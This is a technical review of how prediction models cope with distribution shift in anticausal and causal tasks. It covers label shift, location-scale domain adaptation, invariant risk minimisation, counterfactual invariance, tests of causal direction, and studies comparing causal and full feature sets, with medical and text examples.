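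Some real differences are about as large. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people whose systolic blood pressure was at most 140 mm Hg and 3.8 in people with higher pressure. They also report that about a third of the 23 meta-analyses in the review Habibzadeh cites found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

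Even this modest trend can matter. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% where 20% of people have the disease, and a doctor uses it where 10% do:

| Assumption | P(disease given a positive result) |
|---|---|
| Old prediction, no correction | 69% |
| New prevalence, same specificity | 50% |
| New prevalence, specificity up by 1 point | 53% |
| New prevalence, specificity up by 5 points | 67% |

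Correcting for prevalence gives nearly the right answer at the lower end of the review's range, but overcorrects so much at the upper end that the old prediction is closer to the right answer. So assuming a fixed P(X|Y) seems reasonable for many tests and bad for some.

The review does not show why specificity falls. Selection by symptoms could lower it, as in the fever example, where specificity falls from 80% in the town to 50% in the hospital, and so could a continuous trait. But both would also raise sensitivity where the disease is more common, and sensitivity barely changed in the review.

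Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test in the population where doctors will use it. When that is impossible, recording each case's severity would help, because the test's accuracy at a given severity should vary less between populations than its accuracy for the disease as a whole.

### When the features look different

P(X|Y) can also change because the same label produces different features, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Without any restriction on the change, unlabelled data from the new population cannot help much, since any label could now produce any features. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* restricts it to a location-scale transformation, which stretches and moves each feature by amounts that may depend on the label:

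new feature = w(y) × old feature + b(y)

For example, a blood marker has a mean of 7 in people with a disease and 3 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A laboratory then changes its equipment, and the new readings have two humps, centred on 5 and 11, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. The lower hump contains 80% of the readings.

If the equipment changed all readings in the same way, and higher true levels still give higher readings, the new reading must be 1.5 times the old one plus 0.5. This moves 3 to 5 and 7 to 11, so the lower hump contains the healthy people, and 20% of people have the disease.

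But if the transformation can differ between labels, there is a second solution. The healthy group might have moved from 3 to 11 and the diseased group from 7 to 5, in which case 80% have the disease. Both solutions fit the new readings perfectly, because stretching and moving one normal distribution can turn it into any other.

To rule out the second solution, we need the two groups' distributions to have different shapes. If the readings of people with the disease had a long upper tail and those of healthy people were symmetric, we could recognise each hump by its shape wherever it had moved. More generally, it must be impossible to reproduce one label's distribution by stretching and shifting those of other labels, alone or in combination. Alternatively, we can assume that the smallest change is the most plausible, which here also favours a prevalence of 20%.

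The 2013 paper finds the transformation and the new label distribution by adjusting the old examples until their features match the new unlabelled ones. It compares the two sets with kernel methods, without estimating either set's distribution. We can then train any classifier on the transformed and reweighted examples, including one that predicts the label directly. So even when P(X|Y) changes, we may need to know only how it changes, without modelling P(X|Y) itself.

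Satellite images are a natural application because the same vegetation looks different in other light or on wetter soil. Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf report that the location-scale method classified such images much better than all the alternatives in the 2013 comparison. But they thought the location-scale restriction might be too tight, so they turned to several old populations.

Later methods allow P(X|Y) to change in other ways. *Mapping Conditional Distributions for Domain Adaptation Under Generalized Target Shift* (2022) trains a neural network to map the old features onto the new ones, using optimal transport, a method for finding the map that moves the data as little as possible. A more flexible map can describe more kinds of change, but it can also more easily match a label's old examples to new examples with a different label. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching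 and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) requires only that some representation of the features has the same distribution given the label in both populations, even if P(X|Y) itself changes.

### Why a constant P(Y|X) is the wrong target

Methods for removing spurious features also look for a stable representation, but many of them require a different kind of stability. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. This is hard to compute, so Grunenwald and colleagues used the common approximation, which minimises

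Σ [R(f) + λ × (slope of R(w × f) at w = 1)²], summing over environments

Here f is the model's score for the label, and R is its average loss in one environment. The slope is zero if multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss. Suppose a spurious word agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. A model that relies on this word should be more confident in the first environment than in the second, so the penalty is above zero in at least one of them. λ sets the size of the penalty.

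But in an anticausal task, label shift generally makes the best predictor differ between environments, and removing features doesn't fix this. If 50% of patients have a disease in one hospital and 10% in another, the best predictions differ even when the model uses no features. The method would therefore penalise reliable symptoms as well as spurious features.

A related idea is to predict the label from only its causes, since P(label | its causes) is a mechanism and should stay the same. Jiang and Veitch, in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022), point out that this is useless when the label causes all the features, because the model would have nothing to predict from.

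### The condition that fits anticausal tasks

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a predictor as counterfactually invariant to a factor Z if changing Z, and everything in the text that depends on Z, would not change the prediction. For example, Z could be genre in a model that predicts a film review's star rating from its text. Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" suggests a different genre but should not change the predicted rating.

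Nobody can observe the same review written about a film of another genre, so Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that we can check in ordinary data. If the label causes the features, a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy

f(X) is independent of Z given Y

For example, the predictor must call the same share of truly positive reviews positive in every genre, and likewise for truly negative reviews. This is because the part of the text unaffected by genre depends only on the rating and unrelated noise, so this part contains no information about the genre once we know the rating.

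The condition must include "given Y", because requiring f(X) to be independent of Z overall would force the predictor to make mistakes when Y depends on Z. Suppose that 80% of comedy reviews are positive but only 40% of horror reviews are. A perfect predictor would call 80% of the comedy reviews and 40% of the horror reviews positive, so its predictions would depend on genre overall. Among reviews with the same label, however, its predictions would be the same in both genres, which satisfies the condition.

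The condition also explains how a predictor can be stable when P(X|Y) is not. The distribution of its score for a given label is a mixture:

P(f(X)|Y) = Σ P(z|Y) P(f(X)|Y, z), summing over all values z

If the score f(X) is independent of Z given Y, the second factor, P(f(X)|Y, z), is the same for every z, so the mixture doesn't depend on P(z|Y). P(f(X)|Y) therefore stays fixed when the link between genre and rating changes, as long as P(X|Y, Z) also stays fixed. If P(Y) changes too, this is label shift for f(X), and we can reweight the predictions as before.

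Veitch and colleagues prove that if P(Y) stays the same and only the non-causal association between Y and Z changes, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the old population is also the best such predictor in the new one. It may not be the best predictor overall, because genre helps to predict ratings wherever the old association still holds.

In a causal task, the required condition can be different. Veitch and colleagues consider predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful, without the prediction depending on whether the review is positive. If helpfulness and sentiment are associated because of a hidden common cause, such as the type of product, the predictions must be independent of sentiment overall, not given the label. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so enforcing the condition for the wrong causal direction may discard useful information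 or leave the spurious feature in place. In fairness research, where Z might be sex or race, independence given the label is called equalised odds, and unconditional independence is called demographic parity.

Veitch and colleagues enforce either condition by penalizing differences between groups in the distribution of the model's scores. For an anticausal task, the penalty compares groups only among examples with the same label. A predictor can satisfy the condition without being counterfactually invariant, because the condition concerns groups and not individual reviews. The method also requires Z to be recorded in the training data.

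### Learning the unstable features as well

Jiang and Veitch proposed a method that needs no record of Z, but requires labelled data from several environments. It divides what the model learns into a stable part g and an unstable part h, and requires the two to be independent given the label. In each environment, the model's score is

f(X) = g(X) + M × h(X)

where the weights M can differ between environments but g and h cannot. In a new environment, we can use g alone, or learn new weights from a few labelled examples.

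They compared this with ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation. In an artificial dataset, the stable feature agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The unstable feature agreed 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but 10% in the test environment. They built a second dataset the same way from handwritten digits, with shape as the stable feature and colour as the unstable one. The third dataset was Camelyon, the tissue images from different hospitals.

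| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Jiang and Veitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 10.0% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Artificial data, 10 new labels | 11.6% | 74.3% | 89.3% |
| Coloured digits | 28.2% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| Coloured digits, 10 new labels | 27.3% | 60.2% | 85.3% |
| Camelyon | 70.8% | 71.6% | 77.7% |

The gains from ten new labels show that requiring invariance can reduce accuracy. A predictor restricted to the stable feature cannot exceed 75% accuracy, while a feature that agrees with the label only 10% of the time would give 90% once we know to reverse it.

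The other results are less impressive than they look. Jiang and Veitch tuned every model for the coloured digits on data that already contained the reversal, with colour agreeing with the label only 20% of the time. On Camelyon, Li and colleagues reached 78.3% using ResNets without any special method, though the two studies used different networks and settings. Both artificial datasets kept the labels equally common in every environment, so they do not test what happens when P(Y) changes.

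### Tests of invariant risk minimisation in 2026

Grunenwald and colleagues also kept label proportions constant when they tested invariant risk minimisation on text. They added a spurious feature to three datasets in three ways: as an effect of the label, through a hidden common cause, and by selecting which examples to include. The feature was more reliable in one training environment than in the other, and they reversed its association with the label in the test data.

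| Film genres (anticausal) | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | 20.9% | 70.1% |

On the two causal datasets, news topics and book review helpfulness, the gains were 8 to 56 percentage points. The method therefore worked in both causal directions while label proportions stayed constant. On data that resembled the training data, it reduced accuracy by 2 to 12 points because it did not use a feature that was still useful there.

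The method also helped with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues made this correlation stronger in one training environment than in the other and reversed it in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%. But when they inserted actors' names as a misleading clue to the sentiment of film reviews, the benefit depended on λ. A moderate penalty raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as large made the model much less sensitive to the names but reduced accuracy to 70.4%.

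A second study found almost no benefit. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied what they call provenance shift, a change in the association between the label and the source of the data. For example, a hospital may at first contribute mainly notes from patients with a drug problem, and later send notes from all its patients. A model that has learned to recognise the hospital's writing style will then overestimate drug use there. The condition for avoiding this is the one Veitch and colleagues derived, with the source as Z.

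Tan and colleagues made the label about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and reversed this in the test. They report worst-group accuracy for 18 methods, including these four:

| Worst-group accuracy | Drug use | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
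| Conditional adversarial training | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

Invariant risk minimisation may have done so much worse here than in the experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues because the label proportions differed between environments. Tan and colleagues used the sources as environments. When the labels were balanced overall, about 20% of examples had the label in one source and 80% in the other. They created this difference by sampling, so it is label shift, and no single predictor can be optimal in both environments unless the text determines the label. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this conflict by keeping the label proportions equal.

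Conditional adversarial training has no such conflict. It trains a network so that its internal features carry no information about the source once the label is known, which is close to the right condition for an anticausal task. Yet on average it did no better than ordinary training, so the right condition is evidently not enough if the training method cannot enforce it well.

Downsampling did best and is also the simplest of these methods. It drops examples until the label is equally common in both sources. With 1,000 examples from each source, and the label on 20% of one and 80% of the other, it would keep 200 examples with the label and 200 without it from each. This discards 60% of the data, but the source no longer helps to predict the label, so a direct predictor is much less likely to learn to rely on the source.

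Tan and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy on ordinary data hardly predicted its accuracy after the reversal. But when they varied the strength of the association between source and label in the test data, worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with it. Developers who know the source of each example could therefore resample their test data to estimate how a model would perform under other associations. Both the resampling and the downsampling become difficult when Z has many rare values, such as hundreds of uncommon illnesses, because the rarest combination of label and value limits how many examples remain.

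## Finding out which way a task runs, and tasks that run both ways

Causal and anticausal tasks require different conditions for removing a spurious feature and different corrections after a change in P(Y), so anyone who applies these methods needs to know which way the task runs. The direction depends on how the labels came about rather than on the subject matter, so two datasets with the same images can run in opposite directions.

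### Where the label came from

In digit recognition, the label causes the image if it records the digit the writer intended. If an annotator looked at the image and typed in a digit, the image causes the label. The difference matters for ambiguous images when the digit frequencies change. Suppose that 4% of intended 1s and 4% of intended 7s come out as the same shape. If people write both digits equally often, half of these shapes are 7s, and if they write 7s three times as often as 1s, three quarters are. A model that predicts the intended digit therefore needs a new prior when the frequencies change. But annotators who see only the shape, and label it a 7 in 60% of cases, will probably go on doing so, and a model of their labels then needs no correction. A post office needs the intended digit, though, and those labels only approximate it.

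Some labels are neither a cause nor an effect of the features. In a skin-cancer example by Butler and colleagues, the label is a biopsy result, and the disease causes both the result and the skin's appearance. If biopsies were never wrong, the result could stand in for the disease, and the task would behave like an anticausal one. If they were sometimes wrong, a smaller share of the people labelled positive would have the disease where it was rarer, as with the earlier disease test. Their typical features would change too, so P(X|Y) would not stay fixed, even though the disease still affects the skin in the same way.

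A label can also come from a definition. Butler and colleagues mention sepsis, whose official criteria changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. Such a change can alter both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) even if the patients stay the same.

### The dispute over sentiment

Jin and colleagues classed predicting the sentiment of reviews as anticausal because the reviewer's opinion comes before the text. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, point out that the order can vary. A reviewer may choose a star rating and then write a text to justify it, or may describe the experience, weigh the pros and cons, and then arrive at a rating. In the second case the text causes the label, as it also does when an annotator infers the rating from the text.

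Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to distinguish reviewers who rate first from those who write first. They used the peak-end rule from psychology, the rule that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. They assumed that reviewers who rate first judge quickly and follow this rule, while those who write first weigh everything they mention. A program scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5. In one four-star review, the sentences scored 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The average of all five is 3.9, while the average of the most extreme (4.67) and the last (1.60) is 3.1. The average of all five is closer to the actual rating, so they classified this review as one where the text caused the rating.

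| Dataset | Reviews | Text causes rating | Rating causes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 34,851 | 56% | 44% |
| Amazon | 2,582 | 54% | 46% |
| App Review | 9,696 | 39% | 61% |

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not ask the reviewers which came first. Their method also assigns every review to one of the two groups, even if neither average fits well. A rule unrelated to the true order might split the reviews about as evenly.

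As support, they cite an experiment in which language models predicted the rating from a prompt describing one of the two processes. On Yelp reviews classified as rating-first, the matching prompt raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 62.6 to 76.8, but the mismatched prompt also raised it to 72.5. On the text-first reviews, the matching prompt lowered the score from 58.6 to 54.2, and the mismatched one left it unchanged. Most of the gain on the rating-first reviews did not depend on matching the prompt to the supposed direction, so the experiment does little to confirm the classification. A reviewer's experience also probably influences both the rating and the text, whichever they produce first.

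### What two variables can show

With three or more variables, conditional independences can reveal part of the causal structure. Suppose smoking and asbestos exposure are independent in the population but dependent among people with lung cancer. If there are no hidden common causes, this pattern implies that both exposures cause the cancer. With one feature and one label, there is no third variable to condition on, so a test of direction needs a further assumption about the mechanism.

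A common assumption is additive noise, under which the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. The test works as follows:

1. Fit a curve that predicts X from Y, and subtract its predictions from the actual values of X to get the residuals.
2. Test whether the residuals are independent of Y. Their whole distribution must be the same for every value of Y, not just their average.
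3. Do the same with X and Y swapped.
4. If the residuals are independent of the input in only one direction, conclude that this input is the cause.

In the imprecise thermometer example, the true temperature Y is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the reading is off by up to ½. If we predict the reading from the temperature, the residuals are uniform between −½ and ½ at every temperature, so they are independent of Y. If we predict the temperature from the reading, the residuals depend on the reading. The true temperature can be up to ½ away from the best guess when the reading is 1, but only up to ¼ away when the reading is 0. The test therefore correctly identifies the temperature as the cause.

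The test fails if the function is linear and both the cause and the noise are normally distributed. Suppose the true temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors 0.5. The best guess of the temperature is then a linear function of the reading, and its residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 0.45 at every reading. The residuals are therefore independent of the reading, so both directions pass the test, however much data we collect from this population.

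The causal direction can also be unclear when the label is yes-or-no. If a blood marker has the same spread in people with and without a disease, and only the mean differs, the test favours the disease as the cause. But if the spread is twice as large in one group, the residuals are dependent in both directions. Lyu and colleagues also note that the standard problem assumes that one variable causes the other, which rules out a hidden common cause.

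### Comparing several populations

Labelled data from several populations can help show which way a task runs. If P(X|Y) is the same in all of them but P(Y|X) differs, the label probably causes the features. The opposite pattern suggests a causal task. The influenza clinic showed the first pattern during the epidemic.

This inference can go wrong because it depends on what changed. The neighbouring clinic's referrals keep P(Y|X) the same in an anticausal task, and a case-control study can keep P(X|Y) the same in a causal one. The comparison is a more reliable guide to which conditional to reuse after a similar change, and that is often sufficient for prediction.

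Sometimes neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X) stays the same. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers a hidden factor U that influences both the features and the label. If the distribution of U changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once. Only P(X, Y|U) stays fixed, and nobody can check that without observing U. In the paper's simulation, Y increases with X within every population, but a regression on the pooled data shows it decreasing.

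Knowing how the data arose is usually a better guide to a task's causal direction than algorithms that search for causes, which have had little success on tabular data. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tried invariant causal prediction, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every population. It identified causes in only 1 of 6 tasks. An algorithm based on conditional independences did so in 4 of 14, and it selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though this is more plausibly an effect.

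### Features on both sides of the label

To diagnose lung disease, a doctor may use a patient's smoking history, which is a cause, and a scan, which shows an effect. With C for the causes and E for the effects, the definition of conditional probability gives

P(Y|C, E) = P(Y|C) P(E|Y, C) / P(E|C)

The denominator is the same for every label, so

P(Y|C, E) ∝ P(Y|C) × P(E|Y, C)

This is Bayes' rule with P(Y|C) as the prior. The causes predict the label directly, and the effects then update that prediction through their likelihood.

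Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have the disease, and that the scan is positive for 90% of people with it and 5% of people without it. A positive scan then has a likelihood ratio of 90/5 = 18, so it raises a smoker's odds of disease from 1/9 to 2, a probability of 67%. For a non-smoker, the probability is 15%. The second factor includes C because the causes may affect the scan directly. If smoking leaves marks that resemble the disease, so that 10% of smokers without it have a positive scan, the likelihood ratio for smokers is only 9 and the probability drops to 50%.

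If the share of smokers falls from 30% to 10%, neither factor changes, but a model that uses only the scan becomes wrong. With the original 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of disease after a positive scan falls from 41% to 26% across the whole population. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) proves the general point for traits such as age or body mass index that cause both a disease and a change in a biomarker. In one of its simulations, the trait was present in 40% of the training population, and a predictor that ignored it did worse than random guessing when that share rose above 80%.

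Blaas and colleagues observe that many models for diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms leave out age, sex and body mass index even when these are available. But they warn that including a factor can make a model less robust if the factor is only spuriously related to the disease, for instance through a hidden common cause.

With enough labelled data, a direct predictor of P(Y|C, E) is as good as a model of the two factors when only P(C) changes. If P(Y|C) changes in a known way, for example because a new treatment prevents some cases among smokers, and P(E|Y, C) stays the same, we can correct the direct predictor by multiplying its outputs by P′(Y|C)/P(Y|C) and rescaling them to sum to one.

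Modelling the two factors separately makes it easier to use unlabelled data. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, assume that the causes affect the effects only through the label, so the second factor becomes P(E|Y). Summing over the labels gives

P(E|C) = Σ P(y|C) P(E|y), summing over all labels y

This relation between causes and effects involves no observed labels and still holds when P(C) changes, so the method can learn from unlabelled patients in the new population. It chooses the parameters that maximise a weighted average of two log-likelihoods, one for the labelled patients from the old population and one for the unlabelled patients from the new one.

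In simulations, the method reduced the error rate by up to about 4 percentage points. On an artificial lung-cancer dataset, with smoking and genetics as causes and coughing and fatigue as effects, the error with 8 labelled examples was 23.2%. Adding 256 unlabelled examples reduced it to 20.8%, about the same as the 20.6% from 16 labelled examples alone.

The results on real data were weaker. In a test on protein measurements from cells, the method outperformed the others with 4 labelled examples, but ordinary linear regression did better with 16. A possible reason is that another protein influences several of those measured, which violates the method's assumptions.

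### Choosing a remedy from the causal graph

Butler and colleagues recommend adding a node to the causal graph for whatever differs between hospitals, with arrows to the variables it affects. The choice of remedy then depends on where these arrows lead. They work through several examples:

| Task | What differs between hospitals | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict sepsis from vital signs | Monitoring equipment | Recalibrate the measurements |
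| Detect skin cancer in photographs | How doctors mark suspicious areas | Edit out the marks, or train on images from several hospitals |
| Predict severe dementia from a biomarker and a drug prescription | How early doctors prescribe the drug | Leave out the prescription, or reweight the data |
| Predict readmission for heart failure | Which patients the hospital admits | Weight patients by the inverse of their probability of admission |

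In the dementia example, one hospital prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, so a prescription there means severe dementia is likely soon. A model trained there would overestimate the risk at a hospital that prescribes the drug early. The biomarker should be equally informative at both.

These examples illustrate the reasoning, but Butler and colleagues do not measure how well the remedies work. Some may be impractical, such as the last one, which requires data on people the hospital did not admit. Leaving out an unstable feature can also reduce accuracy more than the shift would, and Butler and colleagues suggest stress-testing the model to check whether it does.

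A few labelled examples from the new population can help with this choice. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms. The first symptom differs between populations with different skin tones, and nobody knows whether the second does. This leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom.

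For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new labels needed to choose reliably between the candidates is inversely proportional to the gap between their squared errors in the new population. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large.

### Do causal features transfer better?

If P(Y | causes of Y) is a stable mechanism, a model that uses only causes should transfer well to new populations. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They put obesity and diet in a broader group of "arguably causal" features, because diabetes can also influence them.

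In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the old and the new populations, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models that used only the clear causes often did little more than predict the most common label. In the five tasks that included clear effects of the label, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new population, although the effects alone predicted no better than a constant even in the old population.

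The study shows that discarding features that are effects of the label can make predictions worse. It compares sets of features, so it doesn't test whether modelling P(X|Y) is better than predicting the label directly. The theory assumes that the features include every cause of the label, and it guarantees only the best worst-case performance when the features can change by arbitrarily large amounts. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they doubt that ordinary datasets meet these assumptions.

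They also suggest an explanation: if the populations are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features almost determine the label. It is not true in general, because label shift is also a reweighting and changes the best threshold.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the supposed causes were often the unstable features. They looked at the three datasets where using only causal features had done worst compared with using all features. Many features classed as causal, such as race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most, while for many non-causal features it hardly changed. They concluded that the features were misclassified or that there were hidden common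 causes.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where a model with only the causal feature beat one with all the features, by reversing the relation between the label and the other features in the test data. But their equation for generating the label includes the "non-causal" features as inputs, so the simulation shows the danger of relying on a relation that reverses, whether or not it is causal.

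Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden common causes. A person's occupation, for example, may reveal something about an unrecorded factor that affects their health. Adding occupation to a model can then improve its predictions in a new population, even if occupation itself has no effect on health.

Changes in P(Y|X) seem to be common in tabular data. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 172 pairs of populations from eight datasets and found that such changes were more prevalent than changes in P(X), which researchers have given more attention. Algorithms designed to be robust to shifts did no better than standard ones. But label shift in an anticausal task also changes P(Y|X), so these results do not show how often P(X|Y) stays fixed.
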